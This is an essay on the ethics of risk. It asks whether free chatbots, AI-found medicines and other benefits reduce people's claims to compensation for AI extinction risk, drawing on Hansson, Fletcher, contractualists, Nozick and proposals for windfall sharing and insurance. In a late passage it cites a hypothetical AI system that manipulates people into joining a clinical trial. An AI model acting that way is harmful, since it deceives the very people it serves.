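# Whether the benefits people already receive from AI offset their claims for imposed AI risk

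## The claim for compensation and what it would mean to offset it

Companies that develop advanced AI expose other people to some risk of catastrophe, and most of those people never agreed to it. Some writers infer that the companies owe everyone compensation, such as a share of AI profits. But many of the people at risk already benefit from AI through free software, new medicines and economic growth. Whether those benefits count against their claim to compensation is a question in the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy that deals with chances of harm.

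Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, illustrate the claim with a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They assume for the sake of analysis that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, could arrive this century and would bring some risk of human extinction. The girl has no part in developing it and never consented to its development, yet she bears her share of the risk. They infer that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. They extend this inference to everyone exposed to the risk, which includes at least every human alive during the transition to superintelligence.

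The paper limits this conclusion to people who give fairness some weight, because it describes which way policy should shift in a world with superintelligence without defending any particular ethical theory. It calls for a "reasonable degree" of compensation or benefit-sharing but gives no formula for what would be "commensurate".

Bostrom and colleagues draw a general rule from the girl's case, the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by somebody else's activity. The compensation is for the risk itself, so it doesn't depend on the harm happening. They think the case for it is strongest where nobody could pay in full afterwards, because the victim is dead or the perpetrator lacks the money or insurance. A court can make a careless driver pay the person he hits, but human extinction would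 leave no court and no claimant, so the girl has to be paid either before the outcome or if the catastrophe never happens.

In another version of the case, the girl is sixteen and has a phone, and a free chatbot helps her with chemistry. Last winter she recovered from an infection by taking an antibiotic that researchers had found with the help of AI. She still had no say in the project, and the risk is as large as before. Do these benefits reduce the compensation she can claim?

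The original example makes this question easy to miss, because readers may assume that a girl who has never heard of AI has not benefited from it. She could have benefited without knowing it, for instance if a clinic used AI to read her X-ray.

In a footnote to the Risk Compensation Principle, Bostrom and colleagues warn against applying the principle in a way that discourages useful experiments and inventions. If a company has to pay for the risks it creates for others but gets no credit for the benefits, its incentives could end up worse than if policymakers had ignored both. This gives policymakers a reason to consider benefits when setting a charge on developers. It is a weaker reason to tell the girl that she has already been compensated, because the footnote is about companies' incentives to invent rather than what they owe her.

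### Terms

**Risk imposition** is exposing another person, through one's own activity, to a chance of harm they did not choose. A man who stores fireworks in a shed against his neighbour's wall imposes a risk on her, while a climber who trusts her own rope puts only herself at risk.

A **risk claim** is what a person can demand because someone imposes a risk on her, whether or not the harm occurs. If the neighbour has such a claim, the man with the fireworks owes her something this year even if nothing burns. The idea fits a common judgment about risky decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* gives the example of officials who send a heavy transport over a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, the decision was right according to any theory that judges decisions only by their results, but most people would not call it right.

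A **received benefit** is a gain from AI that a person already has, such as the girl's recovery. A **prospective benefit** is one she will have only if development succeeds and catastrophe is avoided. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The benefits in this comparison are mostly prospective, since the patient gains extra years only if the operation works. The girl's share of the benefits in the 2020 paper is also prospective, since it is owed only in the good outcome.

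The **baseline** is the alternative against which a benefit or loss is measured. Suppose the new AI-assisted antibiotic cured the girl in four days and an older drug would have cured her in six. The new drug may have saved her life compared with no treatment, but it shortened her illness by only two days compared with the older drug. Measuring the risk also requires a baseline. Bostrom denies that the alternative to superintelligence is a safe world, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. On his baseline, an AI catastrophe would take from the girl the ordinary, mortal life she could otherwise expect. Someone else might compare the present course with slower, more careful development of the same technology, in which case the only benefits that count are those she got because development was faster.

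**Consumer surplus** is the value of a good to its user minus the price paid. If the girl would pay up to $5 a month for the chatbot and gets it free, her surplus is $5 a month. If the company started charging $3, her surplus would fall to $2. Economists use this measure to value free services, which don't show up in sales figures.

An **offset** is any effect by which a benefit cancels or reduces a risk claim. **Netting** is one method of offsetting, which subtracts the value of the benefits from the value of the claim and treats the remainder as the debt. A benefit might also defeat a claim without any arithmetic, for instance by making the whole arrangement fair.

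Philosophers dispute whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm if the shed never burns and the neighbour never hears about the fireworks. Some would instead base her claim on a right not to be exposed, which doesn't require showing harm. Unless exposure grounds some kind of claim, there is nothing for a benefit to offset.

### Permission, compensation and amount

People who argue about AI and compensation easily confuse three questions: whether it is permissible for developers to impose the risk at all, whether they owe compensation if they do, and how much they owe.

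It is hard to say when people may impose even everyday risks on others. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm would itself violate the victim's rights. If any probability would, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. But a numerical threshold looks arbitrary in a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests a right against exposure that other considerations can override, which leaves open when they do. Benefits are an obvious candidate. Under the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's criterion, exposure can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

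Bostrom's surgery comparison also bears on permission. He argues that if a successful launch would give people enough extra years, even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting from the standpoint of people now alive. In his simplest model, the limit is near 97 percent. He presents this as an analysis of people's interests that does not by itself imply a policy. Even so, the comparison leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the patient gains twenty years of life. A LessWrong reader's comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objects that the analogy gives the patient's own preferences no place and lets a social planner decide when to operate.

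A high limit also conflicts with ordinary attitudes to risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane or a drug, though people in an AI lab can use that figure to mean they are extremely uncertain. The article also reports that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless there are more robust methods for keeping it under human direction. He warns that most people could then die.

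Even if the benefits make the risk permissible, people may still be owed compensation. A government may be right to take a strip of somebody's garden for a road and still owe her the price of the land. She will use the road too, which helps to show that it was worth building. But everyone else in the district will use it without having lost a garden, so her shorter journey is a poor reason not to pay her. Philosophers call this a **residual obligation**, meaning a duty that remains after somebody's right is justifiably overridden, such as a duty to compensate, inform or reduce the risk.

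The road takes land from a few people and serves many, whereas an extinction risk from AI falls on nearly everybody, whether or not they use it. A defender of AI development can therefore say that the girl has no unaffected majority to compare herself with. She may be better compared with the companies' shareholders, who bear the same risk but also collect the profits. Bostrom notes that people who take part directly in a successful launch might gain disproportionately, but he leaves such distributional questions outside his paper. Someone could accept his whole case for going ahead and still think that those people owe the girl a share of their gains.

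Conversely, imposing a risk can be wrong even when the people exposed to it have been compensated. If the man with the fireworks pays his neighbour generously, he may owe her no further compensation and still be wrong to store explosives against her wall, particularly if a safe warehouse down the road has space. Developers who have given the public a great deal could likewise be wrong to continue imposing a risk.

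The simplest measure of the compensation due is expected loss, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the fireworks have a 1 percent chance of exploding this year and would do $50,000 of damage, the neighbour's expected loss is $500. For the girl, the probability and size of the harm are both contested, and the loss includes her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a rule of expected loss does not allow for special caution about very large disasters. The rule ranks a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die as better than a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because it means half as many expected deaths. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to fear the larger accident more may want compensation for a risk of extinction to exceed the expected loss.

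Proposals to share AI profits do not set the amount this way. The best known is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), under which a company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, with 1 percent of the world's annual output as an indicative threshold. Under its illustrative schedule, a company earning 2 percent of world output would give up about a tenth of its profits. Such a payment to the public is a **windfall share**. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe describes one way to deliver it that would reach the girl, a trust with every person in the world as an equal beneficiary, perhaps split into smaller trusts of 100,000 people each.

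But O'Keefe and colleagues list four ethical and policy motivations for the scheme, and compensation for risk is not among them. They want to help people who lose their work, spread wealth more evenly, smooth the transition to advanced AI and set a norm for the industry. The payment therefore depends on a company's profit rather than the risk it imposes, so a company that exposed everyone to a grave risk but earned little would owe nothing under the clause. The girl's chatbot might thus weaken her claim to the money as compensation for risk, but not the other reasons for giving it to her. Bostrom and colleagues also offer arguments for sharing that do not rely on her exposure to risk. One is that a hugely richer world could secure a decent income for everyone with a small fraction of its output.

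### Three answers

What the girl's benefits do to her risk claim is the point on which people divide, and there are three positions:

- The benefits cancel the claim: someone who gains enough from AI, on fair terms, can demand nothing more for bearing its risk.
- The benefits reduce the claim: what she has already gained counts as part payment, and the developers owe her the rest.
- The benefits leave the claim untouched: the developers owe her the full amount, whatever else she has gained from AI.

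These answers give different results in the shed example. Suppose the man with the fireworks also clears his neighbour's drive all winter, which is worth $200 to her, and her risk claim is worth the full $500. He owes her $300 on the second answer and $500 on the third. The first answer is harder to apply. If benefits can remove the claim only by outweighing it, the claim survives, because $200 is less than $500. But someone who thinks the neighbours have a fair arrangement, in which each puts up with some danger from the other and both come out ahead, could say he owes nothing, without subtracting the benefit from the claim.

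All three answers allow the girl who has received nothing from AI to claim in full. They differ once she picks up the phone and begins to benefit from AI. Netting, which subtracts benefits from the claim, also treats people differently. It would cancel the claim of an engineer who uses AI all day but barely reduce that of a villager who once took an antibiotic developed with AI, although both could lose their lives in the same catastrophe.

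## The view that benefits can make the risk fair

If benefits are part of a fair arrangement, they may defeat a claim for imposed risk without being subtracted from it. Hansson (2004) develops such a view in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. He starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, then looks for the conditions that override this right. He proposes a rule, finds a case that it gets wrong, and revises the rule.

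### Hansson's five rules

The first rule permits a risk whenever a benefit outweighs it, no matter who receives the benefit. Risk analysts usually reason this way when they compare total expected losses with total benefits. Hansson objects with the example of a polluting industry in Sweden. The Swedish population as a whole gains more economically than it loses in health risks, but the people who live nearby bear all of the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the gains. Under the first rule, the owners could justify the neighbours' exposure by pointing to money that went to other people.

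Hansson gives a harsher example of what this adding up can require. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one available repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. If the managers release the gas instead, he is safe, but each of 10,000 people nearby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and ten if they release the gas, so anyone who only counts expected deaths will send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to the repairman.

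The second rule lets people expose someone to a risk only if she herself gets a greater benefit from it. This protects the neighbours of the polluting plant, but it would also stop traffic. A Stockholm resident gains nothing from a stranger's drive across town, and it slightly raises her chance of an accident or a disease from air pollution. Her driving affects him in the same way, so each could forbid the other to drive. Hansson thinks this rule would stop almost all technology and probably make human society impossible.

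But drivers get something in return for the danger they accept, since anyone who lets others drive may drive too. Hansson's third rule therefore also allows a risk that several people face as part of a system, as long as the system benefits each of them enough to outweigh the risk. This permits driving, but the rule is still too narrow, because people can trade a risk only for the same risk, or, as he puts it, apples for apples but not apples for pears.

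Hansson illustrates the problem with two factories. Anna lives near a factory that makes product A, and Ben lives far away, near one that makes product B. Each factory's emissions slightly endanger the health of the person living nearby. Anna uses only B, and Ben uses only A. Because neither benefits from the nearby factory and they don't face the same risk, under the third rule both factories would have to close. Yet each puts up with a small danger for the other's benefit and gets a useful product in return. In real economies, the chains of exchange are often much longer. Hansson's fourth rule therefore permits a risk if it is part of a social system for risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

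A society with two classes of workers is a counterexample to this rule. The upper class is protected from danger, while the lower class does the dangerous jobs. The system serves the upper class very well and leaves the lower class only slightly better off than people living outside society. The fourth rule permits this system because even the lower class gains from it. Hansson's fifth and final rule adds that the system must be equitable, so the person at risk can insist on a fair share of the advantages as well as a net gain.

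Hansson's final rule also changes what a company has to prove. A risk analyst has to show that the risk is acceptable in general, whereas this rule requires sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith. An AI company would need reasons it could give to the girl with the phone. A forecast of world economic growth would count only if some of that growth reached her.

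### The final rule applied to AI

The exposure is acceptable, then, only if there is an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the girl's advantage.

The system is easy to see on a road, where every driver both creates danger and bears it. In AI, a few companies create the danger and the girl creates none. Hansson's factory example suggests that she may still belong to such a system, since Anna and Ben don't run factories either but take part as customers and neighbours. A defender of the companies could say that the girl takes part in a similar way. She rides buses and takes medicines whose production puts strangers at risk, and some of those strangers use AI, whose production puts her at risk. But the answer depends on how broadly the system is defined. If it includes only AI development, there is much less of an exchange, because others bear danger for her sake only through her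 use of AI.

The system works to her advantage if its benefits to her outweigh its risks to her. The companies' profits count only to the extent that they reach her. So far she has received help with chemistry and a quicker recovery from an infection, which look small next to a chance of losing her life. Most of what AI's defenders promise her is still to come, as in Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery. Drivers, by contrast, get the benefits of driving every day while they bear its risks.

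Hansson doesn't specify a baseline for measuring "advantage". In the two-class example, he compares the lower class with people outside society, a standard so low that nearly any technology would meet it. He needs the equity clause because people can be better off by that standard and still have a good complaint.

Some invented figures illustrate that clause. Suppose the whole arrangement gives the girl benefits worth $1,100 over her life, and bearing the risk is as bad for her as losing $1,000, so she comes out $100 ahead. A shareholder in an AI company bears the same risk and gains $10 million. Someone who relies on netting will conclude that the company owes the girl nothing, because her benefits exceed her claim. Under Hansson's final rule, she can object that $100 is not a fair share.

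A windfall share could answer her objection. If the company paid a large part of its profits into a fund for everyone, the girl would receive more of the gains from the risk, and the arrangement might become equitable. The right payment would depend on what a fair share is, rather than on her expected loss, so it could be far more than $1,000 if the profits were enormous.

The same rule can also count against a windfall share. Suppose competition keeps AI companies' profits ordinary and most of the gains go to users as cheap or free services. The girl's share may then already be fair, and Hansson's rule would give her no ground to demand more, although she could still appeal to poverty or lost jobs. So on this view, the benefits she has received matter as part of a comparison with what other people received, and a company can't show that her share is fair just by showing that she is better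 off than she was.

The girl bears the risk now, while a windfall share would come later and only if a company made extraordinary profits. A binding promise of that share improves her prospects today in a way that a chief executive's good intentions don't. But even a binding promise gives her nothing if the catastrophe happens, so it must be worth enough in the other outcomes to make the whole prospect fair.

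Hansson's rule is also a condition for exposing people to risk at all. If an arrangement fails it, he concludes that the company shouldn't expose the girl to the risk, not that it may do so and owe her compensation. Payment helps only if it makes the arrangement pass.

### The duties that remain

Hansson specifies in a note that a fair arrangement has to override the person's right but does not have to cancel it. An overridden right, unlike a cancelled one, still leaves others with obligations to her, just as a government that takes a strip of someone's garden for a road has a duty to pay for it.

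In *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, Hansson and Peterson (2001) divide the duties that remain for those who impose risks into five main types: compensation, communication, improvement, the search for knowledge and an appropriate attitude. They argue that carrying out these duties conscientiously is essential to making it acceptable to expose others to risk. A company therefore can't justify a risk by its benefits alone and treat the duties as optional. In *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies*, Peterson and Hansson (2004) apply the idea to companies that want to build risky plants near people's homes.

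An AI company is in a similar position, except that the people it puts at risk live everywhere. Communicating would mean telling the public what could go wrong and how likely the company thinks it is. Improving would mean making the systems safer, and searching for knowledge would mean paying for research into dangers that nobody yet understands. An appropriate attitude is harder to check, but a company that treated public fear as a marketing problem would presumably lack it. Providing the girl with a chatbot fulfils none of these four duties. She may benefit a good deal from it and still not know about the risk that its makers impose.

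It is less clear what the duty to compensate her requires, because the company might offer the chatbot as compensation. But it has already cited the chatbot as one of the benefits that justify exposing her to the risk. If the same benefit also fulfills the duty that remains after the exposure is justified, that duty never requires anything. A more natural reading is that the company must do something further for her, though perhaps something small when the arrangement is generous.

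Hansson thinks enough benefits on fair terms can make the exposure acceptable, but the girl can still demand information, safety work and perhaps money.

### Drivers, pilots and people on the ground

Hansson asks whether people share fairly in the advantages of risk, while the American legal scholar George Fletcher asked whether they share equally in the danger. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), Fletcher argued that under tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, a victim has a right to compensation when the risk that injured her was greater than, and different in kind from, any she imposed in return. Two pilots in the same air endanger each other about equally, so neither can recover damages for a collision unless the other was negligent. A homeowner under the flight path poses no danger to the planes, so if one crashes on her house, she can recover even if the pilot flew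 with care.

Fletcher used this principle to explain court decisions that otherwise seem unrelated. In a Minnesota case of 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but still made the shipping company pay. In an English case, water from a new reservoir broke through into a neighbour's coal mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay although he had been free to build it. Fletcher thinks both cases would have gone the other way if the risks had been mutual, for instance if two ships had shared a buoy, or if the reservoir had been in textile country among many other mills and dams.

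He finds in these decisions a principle of equal security, which gives everyone a right to as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must accept the background risks that they all create, such as those from pets and ordinary driving. When someone creates more risk than this, compensation replaces the security that the victim has lost.

AI companies may impose mutual risks on one another, as pilots flying in the same airspace do. If two companies build systems that could escape human control, each endangers the other's staff about as much as its own. Most other people are like a homeowner under the flight path, because they can do nothing to an AI company that compares with what its systems might do to them.

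Her use of AI doesn't change this. Fletcher's test depends on the danger each side creates, and he calls the social usefulness of the risk irrelevant. A homeowner who flies abroad every summer doesn't endanger the planes that pass over her house. If a plane crashes into the house, the airline can't refuse to pay her on the ground that she benefits from flying. A reader who accepts Fletcher's principle should therefore doubt that the girl's benefits count against her claim, however fairly the companies distribute them.

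Fletcher contrasts his principle with a rival approach in tort law, under which the victim of a reasonable risk gets no compensation. On this approach, a risk is reasonable if its benefits to the community exceed its costs, which is close to the first rule that Hansson rejected. Both writers oppose this kind of rule, but Hansson lets a person's own benefits help to justify her exposure, while Fletcher would compensate her even for an injury from a justified risk.

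Fletcher's principle gives the girl a right to compensation after an injury, whereas a risk claim is for the exposure itself. Nor does the principle by itself entitle her to stop the activity, since Fletcher allows that society may need an unequal distribution of risk. A right to sue afterwards would help if a faulty AI system injured her in hospital, but it would be worthless after human extinction. To support payment in advance, one would have to extend Fletcher's reasoning to say that the companies owe her something for lost security because nobody could compensate her later.

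He also allows excuses. A taxi driver who leaps from his moving cab to escape a gunman needn't pay for the harm the cab does, and neither must someone who couldn't have known about a danger. AI companies can hardly plead ignorance of risks that they discuss in public. They might plead compulsion, arguing that a competitor will build the technology if they don't. The comparison with the taxi driver is weak, because nobody is threatening them with violence, and people who do dangerous work such as blasting normally choose it knowing the risks.

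### Whether the gamble is in each person's interest

Contractualism holds that an action is right if it can be justified to each person affected. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, the action must be permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may reject a principle only for reasons that concern individuals, not for the sake of a greater total benefit. According to Erman and Möller's *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (2018), the underlying idea is that a risk must be acceptable to the person who bears it.

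Contractualists disagree about whether to assess people's complaints before or after any harm occurs. James describes a problem with each option in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists consider the complaints people will have afterward, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, because somebody always gets hurt. If they consider only people's expectations beforehand, it is unclear how their view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

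Johann Frick chose the earlier standpoint in 2015, in a view called ex ante contractualism. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains it with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors act. One vaccine is sure to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine has a value of 8 for her, and the risky one has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. Frick therefore recommends it, although about a thousand children will die. The doctors can tell each of those children, or the parents, that the risky vaccine was the best option for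 that child when the choice had to be made.

Frick treats a third vaccine differently. A thousand children would also die with this vaccine, but the doctors know in advance which ones, because a genetic trait makes the vaccine useless for those children. The doctors couldn't tell them that the choice had been in their interest.

If AI's prospects are good enough for every person, developers can offer the girl a similar justification. Her recovery last winter counts toward it only if one asks whether the whole project was a good bet from the start. She keeps the recovery whether or not a company trains another model, so it gives her no reason to accept the next gamble.

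The view can also permit risks to people who gain nothing. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so the expected number of victims is about ten. Ex ante contractualists multiply Jeb's possible loss by that chance, then compare the result with what passengers would lose if nobody could fly. The passengers' loss is larger, so they conclude that flying is permissible. By the same reasoning, developers might be allowed to impose a small enough risk on someone who never benefits from AI. Hansson's final rule would forbid this unless she gained from some wider system.

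Even so, an ex ante contractualist can attach conditions to permitting a risk. Endörfer compares banning air travel, allowing it without compensation and allowing it with compensation, assuming that the costs to society are about the same. Jeb can reject the version without compensation because compensation would make him better off and others would lose little. He could also reject a risk that the airlines could reduce while providing similar benefits. Likewise, the girl could reject an AI plan that left out profit sharing or longer testing if including it would improve her prospects with little loss to anyone else.

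But Endörfer thinks ex ante contractualists can't explain why Jeb should receive substantial help once he is hurt. Suppose $500,000 would make up for his injury. A risk-neutral person would be equally happy with 50 cents now or a one-in-a-million chance of receiving $500,000, so she would prefer a dollar now if the airline offered it. Yet it would be callous to give Jeb a dollar and tell him, after he has lost his arm, that nobody owes him anything more.

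People who fear risk might prefer the insurance to a payment in advance. Endörfer answers that most of them would accept a somewhat larger advance payment, and the difficulty would return. Appealing to a general duty to aid the injured does not help much either. If that duty only gets Jeb to a hospital, ex ante contractualism remains callous. If it gives him the equivalent of $500,000, those who judge risks by their expected victims can permit air travel too, and ex ante contractualism loses the advantage of being less restrictive.

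A free chatbot is like the dollar. A company might give the girl one for years and then, when a faulty AI system injures her, say that she has already been compensated. If Endörfer is right, the company could have counted her benefits correctly and still be acting callously. Hansson's view is less open to this objection, because a duty to compensate can remain even when the arrangement as a whole is fair.

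Rüger also objects with a case in which a villain locks 26 hostages in separate boxes and offers a choice. He can shoot the one weak box, killing its occupant, or the 25 strong ones, whose flying glass will disfigure the occupants and lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save her, since no one else stands to lose nearly as much. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots the strong ones. Ex ante contractualists must now let Zeta die, and Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter so much.

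*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a way around this by discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what people don't know. Whoever is in the weak box will almost certainly die if the villain shoots at it, whether or not anyone can see inside. Others keep the later standpoint. Erman and Möller report that Sune Holm finds an unsupported assumption in Frick's argument and thinks the older view can allow many useful but risky activities after all.

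This dispute probably matters less for extinction than for smaller harms. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, as with falling debris. Extinction with a 5 percent probability is not foreseeable in this sense, and he notes that even those who favour the later standpoint might discount such a harm by its probability. The two sides would disagree more about harms such as those from medical software that is almost sure to misdiagnose somebody.

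### Objections to Hansson's rule

Hansson's final rule depends heavily on the word "equitable", which he doesn't define beyond speaking of a fair share. He calls the rule a preliminary proposal that still needs specifying, both in theory and for practical use. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) complains more broadly that earlier work on which risks are compatible with people's rights had not got beyond "philosophical sketches". His examples are other writers, but the description also fits Hansson's rule, since Hansson himself calls it preliminary.

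The vagueness matters for AI because reasonable people could define a fair share very differently, and a government couldn't choose between their definitions from the rule alone. If a fair share depends on what someone contributed, the girl is due almost nothing and the engineers are due a great deal. If it depends instead on how much risk someone bears, she is due about as much as a shareholder, since extinction would kill them both. That reading would favour something like O'Keefe's trust, with every person as an equal beneficiary.

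Its defenders can reply that a vague standard still settles clear cases. We can see what is wrong with Hansson's two-class society without a full theory of equity, and courts apply the word "reasonable" every day. This reply is fair but limited. The standard is clear enough to rule out an AI industry in which a few thousand people became very rich and everyone else got a slightly better search engine, but not to determine whether a company should give away a tenth of its profits or half.

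Steigleder also starts from different rights than Hansson does. Hansson begins with a right against exposure to risk and looks for exceptions, so anyone who wants to act must justify it. Steigleder gives that person a right too, within limits, to do things that endanger others. He distinguishes risks whose general permission would be intolerable for the people exposed from risks whose general ban would be intolerable for the people who act. Everyday driving plausibly falls in the second group, so a driver need not show each pedestrian that traffic works to her advantage. Hansson can accept part of this, since he and Peterson acknowledge that industries have rights to carry on risky activities. It would still take a further argument to show that training a system that might kill everyone is an everyday freedom like driving.

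Hansson dismisses utilitarianism, which judges actions by total well-being, partly because nobody can know beforehand what to do if only actual results make an action right. Erman and Möller reply that it is disputed whether a moral theory has to guide action at all. A utilitarian could therefore keep judging AI by its actual results, but that is of little use to a government that has to decide about AI before those results are known.

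Hansson's rule also doesn't require consent, although he lists consent among the things that a moral assessment of risk should consider. A company could satisfy every clause of the rule and still expose the girl to risk against her will. He leaves out actual consent for a practical reason, which is that if everyone had to agree, any resident could veto every car and every coal fire. He also rejects hypothetical consent, because people decide about risks by different rules, and a cautious person may refuse a gamble that a bold one accepts. Unanimous consent is no more possible for AI than for traffic, but a government could put the plans of a few AI companies to a public or parliamentary vote much more easily than it could every car journey.

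## The view that benefits count as part payment

Hansson asks whether the girl gets a fair share of what the risk makes possible. A simpler view starts from the purpose of compensation, which is usually to leave a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been. If that is the aim, anything that has already improved her position reduces what the company still owes her:

amount owed = max(0, value of risk claim − countable benefits)

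Suppose bearing the risk for a year is as bad for the girl as losing $600. Her chatbot is worth $60 a year to her, and she would have paid $90 for her quicker recovery last winter. The company then owes her $600 − $60 − $90, or $450. If her benefits were worth $700, the subtraction would give −$100, but the "max" sets the debt at zero, so she never owes the company anything.

In some cases it would be absurd not to subtract benefits. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014), a law article about when courts should subtract them, mentions the operator of a Ponzi scheme who makes small payments to an investor but never returns her capital. If she put in $10,000 and received $2,000, she has lost $8,000. A court that awarded her the full $10,000 would leave her richer than if she had never met him. Someone who favours netting thinks a company would likewise overpay the girl if it gave her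 $600 on top of the $150 in benefits she already has.

The Ponzi case is easy because the operator took money and gave some of it back. It is harder to say which of AI's benefits count as part payment, and people who accept the formula can disagree widely about this.

### Nozick on paying for risk

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers three policies for actions that might violate someone's rights. Society could forbid them, permit them if the person who acts compensates those whose rights he actually violates, or permit them if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not harm follows. Under the third policy, the girl would have a risk claim.

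Nozick notes that people exposed to a risk could pool their payments and use the money to compensate the few who are hurt. This works for falling debris but not for human extinction, which would leave no one to compensate.

For Nozick, full compensation leaves a person no worse off overall than she would have been without the risky activity. Counting benefits as part payment fits this standard well, because medicine can improve her overall position as much as cash can. The standard also excludes benefits that the girl would have had without the AI companies.

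But Nozick also gives reasons against permitting every violation that somebody is willing to pay for. One is that if people may break each other's arms as long as they pay, everyone has to live in fear, and those who are never attacked get nothing for it. Another is that compensation leaves the whole gain with the person who acts. Suppose a company would pay up to $5,000 for permission to expose the girl, and she would accept anything above $600. She could hold out for some of the difference if the company needed her consent, but if it only has to compensate her, it pays $600 and keeps the rest.

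The second objection raises the starting figure but doesn't show that subtraction is wrong. If a fair bargain would have given her $2,800, someone who favours netting can subtract $150 and conclude that the company owes her $2,650. But a company that subtracts her benefits from the lowest price she might have accepted pays her less than she would probably have got by bargaining.

### Apocalypse insurance

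In 2023 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, proposed that AI companies should have to buy what he calls apocalypse insurance. Ordinary liability insurance pays victims after an accident, so an insurer would sell cover against human extinction for next to nothing, since it would never have to pay. Soares concludes that apocalypse insurance must pay in advance, to every person the company endangers. The premiums would depend on how the company behaves, so that reckless development would be too expensive.

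Soares thinks of the payment as a trade. If a company wants to risk someone's life, she would presumably agree to it for some sum, and if the company can't afford that sum, he regards taking the risk anyway as a form of theft. When the risk is small, as with planes flying over a house, a small payment would do. He doubts the world could run such a scheme for AI and favours an internationally enforced shutdown instead. He offers the insurance as the answer that even a strict believer in free markets should accept in principle.

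Soares allows that a company might pay partly with a share of the value its technology captures, though he questions how much credit the company deserves for gains that a safer developer might have offered a little later. That concession helps the netting view, because payment then needn't be cash. The girl already has the chatbot, which gives it an advantage over a promised share of future wealth.

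But both parties to a trade must know what they are exchanging. The girl took the chatbot as a free product, and nobody told her it was compensation for a risk to her life. If a café owner gives a regular customer free coffee for a year and then backs his van into her car, he can't count the coffee toward the cost of repairs. The company could state the exchange in its terms of service, but it would still expose her to the same risk if she refused the chatbot, so she could choose only whether to accept the compensation.

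Companies could abuse promises of future value in a different way. A company that planned to keep 10 percent of the wealth from superintelligence could announce that it would keep 9 percent and call the other 1 percent its premium. On paper, that 1 percent might be worth more than all the money in the world today, but promising it wouldn't make the company any more careful.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, agrees that nobody can sue over extinction, but he wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system does a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The added damages would make the company pay for the larger risk. His example is a system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. The method works only if such near misses are common. If there were a thousand of them for every catastrophe, damages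 could cover a harm a thousand times the largest insurable loss, but if there were only ten, damages probably wouldn't make companies take the most extreme risks seriously. The damages would go to the people hurt in the trial, so the girl would get nothing for her exposure.

Weil doesn't subtract AI's benefits from these damages. He argues that if the benefits outweigh the risks, developers should be willing to keep selling AI, and customers to keep buying it, at higher prices. This assumes developers can collect enough of the value they create, which people who produce new knowledge often can't do.

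### Charging for harms but not crediting benefits

Bostrom and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they wrote their footnote on how a charge would affect innovation. They call harms and benefits to outsiders negative and positive externalities, meaning effects that don't show up in a company's own accounts. An invented project illustrates their warning. It would earn the company $40 million, expose the public to risk worth $100 million, and give the public $150 million of benefits that the company can't charge for. The project is worth doing because its net gain is $90 million. If the government ignores both effects, the company goes ahead. If the government charges for the risk alone, the company would lose $60 million, so it drops the project. If the government nets the benefits against the risk, the company pays nothing and goes ahead.

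Netting also stops bad projects. If the same project gave the public only $30 million in benefits, it would do more harm than good. A company that paid nothing would still go ahead, but one that had to pay the $70 million difference would not.

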